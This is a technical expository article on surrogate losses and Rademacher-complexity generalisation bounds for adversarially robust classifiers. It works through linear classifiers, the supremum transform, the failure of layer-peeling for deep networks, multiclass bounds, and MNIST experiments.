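# Surrogate losses in generalisation bounds for adversarially robust learning

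## Robust risk, Rademacher complexity and the difficulty of the inner maximum

Adversarially robust learning trains classifiers to stay correct when someone makes small, deliberate changes to their inputs. In the usual example, a change to an image that is too small for a person to notice can make an accurate neural network choose the wrong label with high confidence. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a trained classifier can do on new data than on its training data. In robust learning, the bound must account for the worst allowed change to every input, and nobody has a formula for that change when the classifier is a deep network.

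Early work avoided this obstacle by replacing the worst-case loss with a more tractable surrogate and proving a bound for the surrogate. Khim and Loh (2019) took this approach in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, as did Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* and later Gao and Wang (2021). How much such a bound implies about the network's robustness depends on how the surrogate relates to the loss it replaces.

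### Robust risk and the robust generalisation gap

A threat model specifies what the adversary may do. In this literature, the adversary knows the trained classifier $f$ completely and can add any perturbation with $p$-norm at most $\varepsilon$ to each input $x$. When $p=\infty$, the most studied case, every pixel can change by up to $\varepsilon$. When $p=2$, the Euclidean length of the whole change is at most $\varepsilon$. The adversary acts only after training, so the training examples are clean. Rotated images and changes of lighting mostly fall outside this model. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) named richer notions of similarity as a direction for later research.

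Let $\ell(f(x),y)$ be the loss of $f$ on an input $x$ with true label $y$. The adversarial loss is the largest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause:

$$\tilde\ell(f(x),y)=\max_{\|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x'),y).$$

The maximum in this formula is the "inner maximum", so called because training wraps a minimisation over classifiers around it. Averaging the adversarial loss gives two risks. The robust population risk is its expectation over the unknown distribution $\mathcal D$ that produces the data, and the robust empirical risk is its average over the $n$ training examples:

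$$\tilde R(f)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\tilde\ell(f(x),y)\big],\qquad \tilde R_n(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\tilde\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

The robust generalisation gap is $\tilde R(f)-\tilde R_n(f)$. If $\ell$ is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, then $\tilde R(f)$ is the probability that a new input has some misclassified point within distance $\varepsilon$.

A one-dimensional example shows how this gap can differ from the ordinary one. Suppose the labels $+1$ and $-1$ are equally likely, the product $yx$ is uniform between 0 and 2, and the classifier predicts the sign of $x$. It never errs on clean data. An adversary with $\varepsilon=0.5$ can push an input across zero whenever $yx<0.5$, which happens a quarter of the time, so the robust population risk under the 0-1 loss is 0.25. Suppose the training inputs are 0.7 and 1.6 with label $+1$, and $-0.9$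 and $-1.8$ with label $-1$. All four lie more than 0.5 from zero, so the robust empirical risk is 0. The robust generalisation gap is therefore 0.25, while the ordinary gap is 0. About 32% of samples of size four contain no point that the adversary can push across zero.

A small robust generalisation gap does not imply that a network is robust. In *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained VGG-19, a convolutional image network, in the ordinary way and then attacked it. The attack succeeded on every training and test image, so the gap was zero even though the network had no robustness.

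The first bounds were motivated by a large gap between robust risk on training and test data in networks that do learn to resist attack. The standard training method approximates the inner maximum by projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point near the input and takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss, moving the point back into the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. The network is then trained on the resulting point. Yin and colleagues reported that PGD training of a ResNet, a common image architecture, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, reached about 96% robust accuracy on the training images but only 47% on the test images (robust risks of roughly 0.04 and 0.53). In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, a network of this kind classified 87.3% of unperturbed test images correctly, so the failure is mostly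 one of robust generalisation.

These accuracies are upper bounds on the network's true robust accuracy, because PGD finds a bad input that may not be the worst one. Mądry and colleagues measured 50.0% accuracy against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty, but errors of a few points cannot account for a gap of 49 points. Later experiments also found a large gap. Xiao and colleagues report a robust training error of 0.02% and a robust test error of 58.92% for an adversarially trained VGG-19, though better training recipes have narrowed the gap.

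One explanation is that robust learning needs more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for an artificial problem in which the two classes are overlapping Gaussians in $d$ dimensions. They chose the overlap so that a single example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% ordinary error. Against an adversary with $p=\infty$ and constant $\varepsilon$, every learning algorithm needs a number of examples that grows like $\sqrt d$, up to a logarithmic factor. This result holds for any algorithm, but only for that family of distributions. The same paper describes a second, binary distribution on which a simple thresholding step removes the need for extra examples. Rademacher complexity, by contrast, allows any distribution but requires a choice of function class.

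### The Rademacher bound

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can correlate with random signs. Take a sample $S=(z_1,\dots,z_n)$ and draw independent signs $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n$, each $+1$ or $-1$ with probability one half. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class $\mathcal H$ is

$$\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal H)=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i h(z_i)\Big].$$

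The supremum is inside the expectation, so the choice of $h$ may depend on the signs. A class with a single function has complexity 0, because positive and negative signs cancel on average. A class of 0-1 losses that can produce every pattern of zeros and ones on the sample has complexity $1/2$, because for any draw of signs, some member equals 1 exactly where the sign is positive.

The complexity enters a standard bound that goes back to Bartlett and Mendelson. Let $R(f)$ and $R_n(f)$ be the ordinary population and empirical risks, let $\mathcal F$ be the class of classifiers, and write $\ell_{\mathcal F}$ for the class of functions $(x,y)\mapsto\ell(f(x),y)$ with $f\in\mathcal F$. If the loss lies between 0 and $C$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training sample, every $f\in\mathcal F$ satisfies

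$$R(f)\le R_n(f)+2\,\mathfrak R_S(\ell_{\mathcal F})+3C\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The inequality holds for all classifiers in the class at once, so it also holds for whichever one the training algorithm picks. The last term, which is there so that the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, is small. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, $C=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, it is about 0.018. Whether the bound is useful therefore depends almost entirely on the complexity. The rich class above has complexity $1/2$, which the bound doubles to 1, so the bound is vacuous because no error rate exceeds 1.

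The adversarial version needs no new proof. The adversarial loss is just another function of $(x,y)$ with the same range, so Yin and colleagues could apply the theorem to the class $\tilde\ell_{\mathcal F}$ of adversarial losses:

$$\tilde R(f)\le\tilde R_n(f)+2\,\mathfrak R_S(\tilde\ell_{\mathcal F})+3C\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

They print a superfluous factor $C$ on the complexity term in both bounds. Xiao and colleagues omit it, and the two versions agree for losses between 0 and 1. The quantity $\mathfrak R_S(\tilde\ell_{\mathcal F})$ is the adversarial Rademacher complexity. Yin and colleagues also point to a known lower bound showing that Rademacher complexity matches the largest gap in the class up to constants. The largest gap belongs to the worst member of the class, so the classifier that training returns may generalise far better.

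To turn the bound into numbers one has to estimate the complexity, and the usual opening move is to get rid of the loss. Suppose the loss has the form $\phi(yf(x))$, where $\phi$ is $L$-Lipschitz: a change of $t$ in its argument changes its value by at most $Lt$. The contraction inequality of Ledoux and Talagrand then gives

$$\mathfrak R_S(\ell_{\mathcal F})\le L\,\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F).$$

The proof handles one example at a time. With all signs except $\sigma_1$ fixed, averaging over the two values of $\sigma_1$ leaves a supremum over pairs of classifiers $f$ and $g$, in which the first example contributes half the difference between their losses. This difference is at most $L|f(x_1)-g(x_1)|$. The other terms are symmetric in $f$ and $g$, so we can drop the absolute value by swapping $f$ and $g$ whenever $f(x_1)-g(x_1)$ is negative. This gives the original expression with the first example's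 loss replaced by $L$ times the classifier's output. Repeating the step for the remaining examples gives the inequality.

In the adversarial setting, contraction removes the loss but leaves the adversary. If $\phi$ never increases, so that a higher $yf(x)$ never means a higher loss, the adversary's best strategy is to make $yf(x')$ as small as possible, and

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon}\phi(yf(x'))=\phi\Big(\min_{\|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon}yf(x')\Big).$$

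Contraction then removes $\phi$, and it remains to bound the complexity of the class $\tilde{\mathcal F}$ of functions $(x,y)\mapsto\min_{x'}yf(x')$. This minimum has a closed form for linear classifiers, but for a network with even one hidden layer, finding it means minimising a function that can have many local minima.

The inner maximum is less difficult numerically than it sounds. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They noted that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist. The points PGD reached were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region. An attack may therefore estimate the size of the maximum quite well while revealing little about its location, and it is the location that causes difficulty in the usual complexity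 proof for deep networks.

### Why peeling off layers fails

The usual proof treats a deep network one layer at a time. Consider a network with $l$ layers and a single output,

$$f(x)=W_l\,\rho(W_{l-1}\,\rho(\cdots\rho(W_1x)\cdots)),$$

where $\rho$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Let each weight matrix $W_j$ have Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) at most $M_j$, and let each input have Euclidean norm at most $B$. Write $f(x)=W_l\,\rho(h(x))$, where $h$ is the network formed by the first $l-1$ layers. In the version that Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, set out, the argument without an adversary is

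$$\begin{aligned}
\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F_l)&=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_{h,\,W_l}\;W_l\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\rho(h(x_i))\\
&\le\frac{M_l}{n}\,\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_{h}\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\rho(h(x_i))\Big\|\\
&\le\frac{2M_l}{n}\,\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_{h}\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,h(x_i)\Big\|.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line pulls $W_l$ out of the sum. For given signs and a given $h$, the sum is a fixed vector, and the best $W_l$ points along it, which gives the second line. The third line applies contraction again, this time to the ReLU, and introduces a factor of 2 because the sum and its negative have the same norm. This removes the last layer and leaves an expression of the same form for a network with $l-1$ layers on the same inputs. Repeating the step removes the other layers until only the inputs remain. Because the signs are random, the cross terms in the squared norm average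 to zero, so the average of $\|\sum_i\sigma_ix_i\|$ is at most $B\sqrt n$.

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) used this kind of induction in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* to obtain a bound of order $B\,2^l\prod_jM_j/\sqrt n$. Golowich and colleagues carried out the peeling inside a logarithm, where the factors of 2 add instead of multiplying, and replaced $2^l$ with $\sqrt{2l\log2}+1$. For ten layers, this reduces the factor from 1,024 to about 4.7. Sellke (2023) further weakened the dependence on depth in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*.

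Now add the adversary. Let $x_i^*(W_1,\dots,W_l)$ be the allowed input that makes $y_if$ smallest. The random signs absorb the labels $y_i$, and the first line becomes

$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal F}_l)=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_{W_1,\dots,W_l}W_l\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\rho\big(h(x_i^*(W_1,\dots,W_l))\big).$$

The sum is no longer a fixed vector that $W_l$ multiplies. Changing $W_l$ moves the worst inputs, and with them the vector. One can still pull out the factor $M_l$, but $W_l$ stays behind in the argument of $h$. Xiao and colleagues grant the contraction step as well, to see where it leads, and arrive at

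$$\frac{2M_l}{n}\,\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_{W_1,\dots,W_l}\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,h\big(x_i^*(W_1,\dots,W_l)\big)\Big\|.$$

The recursion fails at its first step. To continue, this quantity would have to be the adversarial complexity of networks with $l-1$ layers, but there the adversary attacks the shorter network, at inputs $x_i^*(W_1,\dots,W_{l-1})$ that generally differ from those it chooses against the full network.

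A small network illustrates the dependence. Let the clean input be 0, let $\varepsilon=1$ and $y=+1$, and let the hidden layer compute $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(-x)$. With output weights $(1,-1)$ the network computes $x$, and the worst input is $-1$. With output weights $(-1,1)$ it computes $-x$, and the worst input is $+1$. With $(1,1)$ it computes $|x|$, and the clean input is already the worst. The hidden layer is the same in all three cases, but its values at the worst input are $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,0)$, so the last layer cannot be analysed on a single sample of hidden values.

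Letting the supremum range over all allowed inputs, whether or not they are worst for any network, decouples the layers, but the perturbations can then depend on the random signs and align with them. With $p=2$, they can add as much as $n\varepsilon$ to the norm of the sum. After division by $n$, a term proportional to $\varepsilon$ remains however large the sample grows, so the resulting generalisation bound is of little use.

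The other standard approach runs into the same obstacle. It uses the covering number, which is the number of networks needed to approximate every network in the class to a given accuracy, and it also works through the layers on a fixed sample. Xiao and colleagues observe that with an adversary present, two nearby networks have different worst inputs, so the distance between them no longer compares them at the same input. The familiar proofs therefore do not bound the adversarial complexity of deep networks, and no others were available in 2018, but this does not show that the complexity is large.

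### Two meanings of "surrogate"

Learning theorists already used "surrogate" in another sense, for a continuous function that replaces the 0-1 loss and is never smaller than it. Users of a classifier care about the 0-1 loss, but it jumps from 0 to 1 and so has no Lipschitz constant, which rules out contraction. Khim and Loh use the hinge loss, $\max\{0,1-yf(x)\}$, among other surrogates. Yin and colleagues use the ramp loss for multiclass problems. It depends on the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest other score (in binary problems, $yf(x)$). The ramp loss is 1 when the margin is zero or negative, falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises to a chosen value $\gamma$, and stays at 0 beyond it.

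The ramp loss is at least the 0-1 loss and at most the indicator that the margin is $\gamma$ or less. Yin and colleagues use this to derive a margin bound, in which the robust error on new data is at most the fraction of training examples whose margin an adversary can push down to $\gamma$ or below, plus twice the adversarial Rademacher complexity, plus the confidence term. The ramp loss has Lipschitz constant $1/\gamma$, so a larger $\gamma$ gives a smaller factor in the contraction step but counts more training examples as failures.

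None of this removes the inner maximum. In the one-dimensional example above, the training input 0.7 has hinge loss 0.3 when clean and 0.8 after the adversary moves it to 0.2. The 0-1 loss is 0 at both points, so 0.8 overstates it, but 0.8 is the exact adversarial hinge loss.

A surrogate adversarial loss replaces the maximum itself with a function that one can compute, or at least analyse, without searching over perturbations. This replacement distinguishes the bounds of Khim and Loh, Yin and colleagues, and Gao and Wang. The two kinds of substitution can occur together. Yin and colleagues start from the ramp loss and then replace its worst case as well.

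An upper surrogate is never below the adversarial loss, so any upper bound on its expected value also bounds the robust population risk. A classifier can do well on a lower surrogate, which never exceeds the adversarial loss, and still be vulnerable to attack. The difference between a surrogate and the adversarial loss is its slack, which may vary across networks and inputs. Linear classifiers don't need a surrogate because the worst-case perturbation has a closed form.

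## Linear classifiers, where the worst case has a formula

A binary linear classifier gives each input the score $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$ and predicts its sign. Given the weights $w$, one can write down the worst perturbation without a search, and the usual complexity proof works with one extra term. Khim and Loh, and independently Yin and colleagues, reached nearly the same upper bound but drew rather different conclusions from it.

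### The supremum transform

Khim and Loh describe the adversary's effect as a change to the classifier. Their supremum transform $\Psi$ replaces the score at $x$ with the worst score that the adversary can reach, given the label:

$$\Psi f(x,y)=\begin{cases}\min_{\|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon}f(x') & \text{if } y=+1,\\[2pt] \max_{\|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon}f(x') & \text{if } y=-1.\end{cases}$$

The transformed function takes the label as an input because the adversary pushes the score down for positive examples and up for negative ones. For a loss that never increases as $yf(x)$ rises, such as the hinge, ramp or cross-entropy loss, the adversarial loss of $f$ is therefore the ordinary loss of $\Psi f$:

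$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x'),y)=\ell(\Psi f(x,y),y).$$

The ordinary risk of $\Psi f$ is then the robust population risk of $f$. This holds for any binary classifier, including a deep network, but it is useful only if we can compute $\Psi f$.

For a linear classifier one can. Moving the input from $x$ to $x'$ changes $yf$ by $y\,w\cdot(x'-x)$. Let $q$ be the dual exponent of the attack norm, defined by $1/p+1/q=1$. Hölder's inequality limits the size of this change to $\|w\|_q\|x'-x\|_p$, and some perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ always attains the limit in the harmful direction. The margin after the attack is therefore

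$$y\,\Psi f(x,y)=y(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\|w\|_q.$$

When $p=\infty$, the adversary moves every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of $yw_j$, and the margin falls by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. When $p=2$, the adversary moves the input straight towards the decision boundary. When $p=1$, it moves a single coordinate with the largest absolute weight by $\varepsilon$. With $w=(3,-4)$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, these three attacks lower the margin by 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4.

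The reduction is the same at every input. In a network the worst perturbation depends on the input and on all the weights together, which is why peeling off layers fails. Here a single number, $\|w\|_q$, captures everything the adversary can do. (Khim and Loh's tree transform for deep networks uses the same formula in the first layer.)

### Khim and Loh's risk bound

Suppose the training inputs have Euclidean norm at most $B$, and the weights satisfy $\|w\|_2\le M_2$ and $\|w\|_q\le M_q$. Khim and Loh prove that

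$$\mathfrak R_S(\Psi\mathcal F)\le\frac{M_2B}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\varepsilon M_q}{2\sqrt n}.$$

Leaving the intercept aside, the sum inside the Rademacher complexity of the transformed class is

$$w\cdot\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_ix_i\;-\;\varepsilon\|w\|_q\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_iy_i.$$

The supremum of the sum is at most the sum of the suprema of its two parts. The part without $\varepsilon$ is the ordinary complexity of linear classifiers, and gives $M_2B/\sqrt n$. The other part, the adversary's contribution, is $\varepsilon\|w\|_q$ times a random number that doesn't depend on $w$. If that number is negative, the supremum is at most zero. Otherwise it is at most $\varepsilon M_q|\sum_i\sigma_iy_i|$. The two cases are equally likely, and the expected absolute value of a sum of $n$ random signs is at most $\sqrt n$, so the expectation is at most $\varepsilon M_q\sqrt n/2$. Dividing by $n$ gives the second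 term.

The signs can cancel because the adversary subtracts the same amount from every margin. An intercept of size at most $\beta$ would add at most $\beta/\sqrt n$. Khim and Loh's statement omits this term, but the omission doesn't affect the adversarial term.

Their Corollary 1 puts the estimate into the Rademacher bound. For a non-increasing loss with values between 0 and 1 and Lipschitz constant 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier in the class satisfies

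$$\tilde R(f)\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\Psi f(x_i,y_i),y_i)+\frac{2M_2B}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\varepsilon M_q}{\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The average on the right is exactly the robust empirical risk, and the formula for $\Psi f$ makes it as easy to compute as the ordinary empirical risk. The adversary raises the bound because the robust empirical risk is higher than the ordinary one and the generalisation term grows by $\varepsilon M_q/\sqrt n$.

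A second version of the corollary, for the hinge loss $\ell_h$, separates the clean loss from the damage done by the attack. It replaces the robust empirical risk with

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_h(f(x_i),y_i)+\varepsilon\|w\|_q\cdot\frac{k}{n},$$

where $k$ is the number of training points whose margin is below 1 after the attack. The hinge loss rises by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_q$ when the margin falls by that amount, and it doesn't rise at all if the margin stays at 1 or above. Take $\varepsilon\|w\|_q=0.2$. A point with clean margin 1.3 still has margin 1.1 after the attack and adds nothing. A point with clean margin 1.1 drops to 0.9, so its hinge loss rises from 0 to 0.1, but the formula adds 0.2. This version is therefore looser in general.

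The extra term can remain even if the classifier gets the attacked points right, so Khim and Loh's remark that it disappears in that case is slightly too strong. The point at 0.9, for example, is on the correct side but still counts towards $k$. Their proof covers only the hinge loss capped at 1, because the Rademacher bound needs a bounded loss. The capped loss is never below the 0-1 loss, so the right-hand side still bounds the robust error rate.

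If every training point counted towards $k$, the extra term would be $\varepsilon\|w\|_q$, an ordinary penalty on the norm of the weights. Khim and Loh note that essentially the same penalty arises in Wasserstein distributionally robust learning, where the adversary may shift the whole data distribution. That adversary is usually limited only in the average distance it moves inputs (or the average of some power of that distance), so it can move a few inputs a long way. It is stronger than an adversary who must stay within $\varepsilon$ of each input, and guarding against it is needlessly conservative when a good robust linear classifier exists.

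The formula also makes robust training tractable. Khim and Loh propose to minimise the robust hinge loss directly:

$$\min_{w,b}\;\sum_{i=1}^n\max\{0,\;1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)+\varepsilon\|w\|_q\}.$$

Each term is the maximum of zero and a convex function of $(w,b)$, so the problem is convex and a standard solver can find a global minimum, which PGD training of a network does not guarantee. Because the norm is inside the maximum here, the penalty has no effect for training points whose margin is large enough to make the term zero.

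Khim and Loh also suggest minimising the looser bound. That objective is not convex, because $k/n$ depends on the classifier, so they fix the fraction at each of $0,1/n,\dots,1$ in turn, solve the resulting regularised problem, and keep the solution with the lowest true objective. With $q=2$ each problem is essentially a support vector machine. This method requires solving $n+1$ convex problems instead of one and optimises a weaker bound, but it is appealing because it is linked to familiar regularisation. They report no experiments with either method.

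### How the dimension enters

Khim and Loh's bound contains no explicit dimension, but one may be hiding in $M_q$. Yin and colleagues bring it into the open for attacks with $p=\infty$, where $q=1$. They leave out the intercept and constrain the weights in a single norm, $\|w\|_r\le W$. Let $\mathcal F$ be this class of linear functions and $\tilde{\mathcal F}$ the class of attacked margins $(x,y)\mapsto\min_{x'}y\,w\cdot x'$. Their Theorem 2 states that for some universal constant $c$ between 0 and 1,

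$$\max\Big\{\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F),\;c\,\varepsilon W\frac{d^{\,1-1/r}}{\sqrt n}\Big\}\le\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal F})\le\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F)+\varepsilon W\frac{d^{\,1-1/r}}{\sqrt n}.$$

The maximum of two numbers is at least half their sum, so the upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor. A vector of $r$-norm 1 has 1-norm at most $d^{1-1/r}$, with equality when all its entries have the same absolute value. This maximum is 1 for $r=1$, $\sqrt d$ for $r=2$ and $d$ for $r=\infty$.

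To see where both sides come from, write $u=\sum_i\sigma_iy_ix_i$ and $s=\sum_i\sigma_i$. By the formula for the attacked margin,

$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal F})=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_{\|w\|_r\le W}\big(w\cdot u-\varepsilon s\|w\|_1\big).$$

The upper bound follows as in Khim and Loh's proof, with $Wd^{1-1/r}$ in place of $M_q$. For the lower bound, we pair each draw of the signs with its opposite, which turns $u$ into $-u$ and $s$ into $-s$. If $w^*$ is the allowed vector that maximises $w\cdot u$, we can use $w^*$ for the original draw and $-w^*$ for the opposite one. The two vectors have the same 1-norm, so the adversary's terms cancel and the average over the two draws is $w^*\cdot u$, as it would be without an adversary. Hence $\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal F})\ge\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F)$.

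The dimension comes from a different choice of weights. When $s$ is negative, take entries of equal size whose signs match those of $u$. Then $w\cdot u$ is at least zero and the adversarial term equals $\varepsilon|s|Wd^{1-1/r}$. When $s$ is positive, take $w=0$. Khintchine's inequality puts the average of $|s|$ at no less than $\sqrt{n/2}$, so this choice proves the remaining lower bound with $c=1/(2\sqrt2)$, about 0.35. (The published proof passes through an exact formula for the supremum that can fail when $\varepsilon s$ is larger than some entry of $u$, but the theorem is correct.)

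*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) extended the result to every attack norm. The factor $d^{1-1/r}$ becomes $\max\{d^{\,1-1/p-1/r},1\}$, and the constants are $1/2$ in the upper bound and $1/(2\sqrt2)$ in the lower. The new factor equals 1 whenever $r\le q$, which removes the dependence on dimension. Limiting the Euclidean norm of the weights is enough to achieve this for Euclidean attacks, but attacks with $p=\infty$ require a limit on the 1-norm.

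The exponent makes a large difference at realistic sizes. MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has $n=60{,}000$ training images with $d=784$ pixels each. The table gives the extra term in Yin and colleagues' upper bound for $\varepsilon=0.1$, first with $W=1$ and then with the smallest $W$ that allows a classifier whose weights are all $1/784$.

| Norm on the weights | Extra term, $W=1$ | $W$ needed for equal weights of 1/784 | Extra term with that $W$ |
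|---|---|---|---|
| $r=1$ | 0.0004 | 1 | 0.0004 |
| $r=2$ | 0.011 | 1/28 | 0.0004 |
| $r=\infty$ | 0.32 | 1/784 | 0.0004 |

For a loss with Lipschitz constant 1, the risk bound doubles these figures, so with $r=\infty$ and $W=1$ the adversary alone adds 0.64. But the column for $W=1$ compares very different classes, since $r=\infty$ allows each of the 784 weights to have absolute value up to 1, while $r=1$ requires the absolute values to sum to at most 1. If $W$ is just large enough to include a classifier with equal weights, all three constraints give the same extra term. A classifier that uses a single pixel with weight 1 needs $W=1$ in all three norms, so the 1-norm constraint gives the smallest term for it.

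The ordinary complexity $\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F)$ also depends on the norm. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, a standard bound listed by Awasthi and colleagues limits it to $W\sqrt{2\log(2d)/n}$ for $r=1$, which is about 0.016 at $W=1$. For $r=2$ the bound is $WB/\sqrt n$. Since $B$ is at most 28, this is at most 0.114 at $W=1$ and 0.004 at $W=1/28$. By these estimates, the 1-norm constraint gives the smaller bound for the single-pixel classifier and the Euclidean constraint gives the smaller bound for the equal-weights classifier, even after adding the adversarial term.

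The ordinary complexity can also grow with dimension, which makes the "unavoidable" dependence in the adversarial term less striking. The ordinary complexity has no explicit factor of $d$, but it depends on the Euclidean norm of the inputs, which can be as large as $\sqrt d$ for an image with pixels between 0 and 1. For $r=2$ the adversarial term is $\varepsilon$ times this worst case. Unlike the ordinary complexity, the adversarial term doesn't fall when the inputs are shrunk, because an attack with $p=\infty$ has Euclidean length up to $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ however small the image is.

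Khim and Loh concluded that adversarial perturbations have a limited effect on generalisation, while Yin and colleagues, with nearly the same upper bound, concluded that their theory gives evidence for why robust generalisation is hard. Much of the disagreement depends on which norm stays fixed as the dimension grows. If $M_q$ is fixed, the adversary adds $\varepsilon M_q/\sqrt n$ to the bound in any dimension. If only the Euclidean norm is fixed and $p=\infty$, then $M_q=M_1$ can grow like $\sqrt d$. Yin and colleagues extend this $\sqrt d$ growth to neural networks, which can reproduce linear functions.

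Their lower bound is also limited evidence about error rates, because it concerns the attacked margins before any loss is applied. Contraction only bounds the complexity of the losses from above, and that complexity can be much smaller than the margins' because a bounded loss can flatten large differences between margins. Yin and colleagues also cite a result of Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal that an adversary does not increase the VC dimension of linear classifiers (the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way). A guarantee based on VC dimension therefore gets no worse under attack, whereas one based on norms does. Yin and colleagues reply that norm-based bounds are often tighter, and that the VC result does not explain the observed difficulty of robust generalisation.

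### More than two classes

With $K$ classes, a linear classifier has a weight vector $w_k$ for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin of class $y$ over a rival $k$ is a linear function with weights $w_y-w_k$, so the attack lowers it by exactly $\varepsilon\|w_y-w_k\|_q$. The attacked margin is the smallest of these reduced margins over all rivals.

Khim and Loh instead transform each score separately. They lower the correct class's score by $\varepsilon\|w_y\|_q$ and raise every other score by $\varepsilon\|w_k\|_q$, as if the adversary could choose a different perturbation for each class. With more than two classes, they therefore use an upper surrogate even for linear classifiers, and this upper bound on the adversarial loss can be loose. Take $p=\infty$, with $w_1=(3,1)$ for the correct class and $w_2=(2,1)$ for another. The difference is $(1,0)$, so the adversary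 can lower the true margin between them by only $\varepsilon$. The separate transforms lower it by $4\varepsilon+3\varepsilon=7\varepsilon$, because they lower the first score and raise the second by the maximum amounts, although the perturbation that lowers the first score by $4\varepsilon$ also lowers the second by $3\varepsilon$.

Both papers also pay for the number of classes in the complexity term. With the ramp loss of width $\gamma$, Khim and Loh's bound is

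$$\tilde R(f)\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\Psi f(x_i,y_i),y_i)+\frac{8K}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{M_2B}{\sqrt n}+\frac{4K}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon M_q}{\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $M_2$ and $M_q$ now limit the norms of each class's weights. For ten classes and $\gamma=1$, the factors 2 and 1 of the binary bound become 80 and 40. Khim and Loh suggest that a covering-number argument might remove the dependence on $K$, though for networks the existing tools would bring in further terms that depend on depth.

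Yin and colleagues keep the exact attacked margin in their Theorem 4, which is again for $p=\infty$. The robust error rate is at most the fraction of training points whose attacked margin is $\gamma$ or less, plus the usual confidence term, plus

$$\frac{2WK}{\gamma}\left[\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt K\,d^{\,1-1/r}}{\sqrt n}+\frac1n\sum_{y=1}^K\mathbb E_\sigma\Big\|\sum_{i:\,y_i=y}\sigma_ix_i\Big\|_{r'}\right],$$

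where $r'$ is the dual exponent of $r$. The factor $K$ appears because they write the adversarial loss as a maximum over $K$ functions, one for each possible rival, and bound the complexity of the maximum by the sum of the complexities. The $\sqrt K$ comes from splitting the training set by label. A class with $n_y$ examples contributes a term proportional to $\sqrt{n_y}$, and the sum of these is at most $\sqrt{Kn}$.

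The adversarial term thus grows like $K^{1.5}$. With ten classes, $\gamma=1$ and the MNIST figures above, it is about 0.026 for $r=1$, 0.72 for $r=2$ and 20 for $r=\infty$, where the bound is vacuous. Khim and Loh's corresponding term for weights of 1-norm at most 1 is 0.016, smaller than 0.026, but their empirical term includes the slack of the separate transforms, and neither bound is always better.

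### Experiments on MNIST

The linear theory predicts that limiting the 1-norm of the weights narrows the robust generalisation gap and that a higher input dimension widens it. Yin and colleagues tested both predictions on MNIST. They trained ten-class linear classifiers on adversarial examples with $p=\infty$, minimising the cross-entropy loss plus $\lambda$ times the 1-norm of the weight matrix. Each run used 1,000 images drawn at random from the training set, few enough to make the gap easy to see. They computed the adversarial examples from the formula for the attacked margin rather than by PGD. The resulting perturbation is the worst possible for classification errors, but with more than two classes it may not be the worst for the cross-entropy loss.

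For each combination of $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ they did ten runs with fresh samples. The gap shrank as $\lambda$ increased, as the theory predicts. A smaller gap alone doesn't make 1-norm regularisation a good defence, since a penalty strong enough to make all the weights zero would close the gap and leave a useless classifier.

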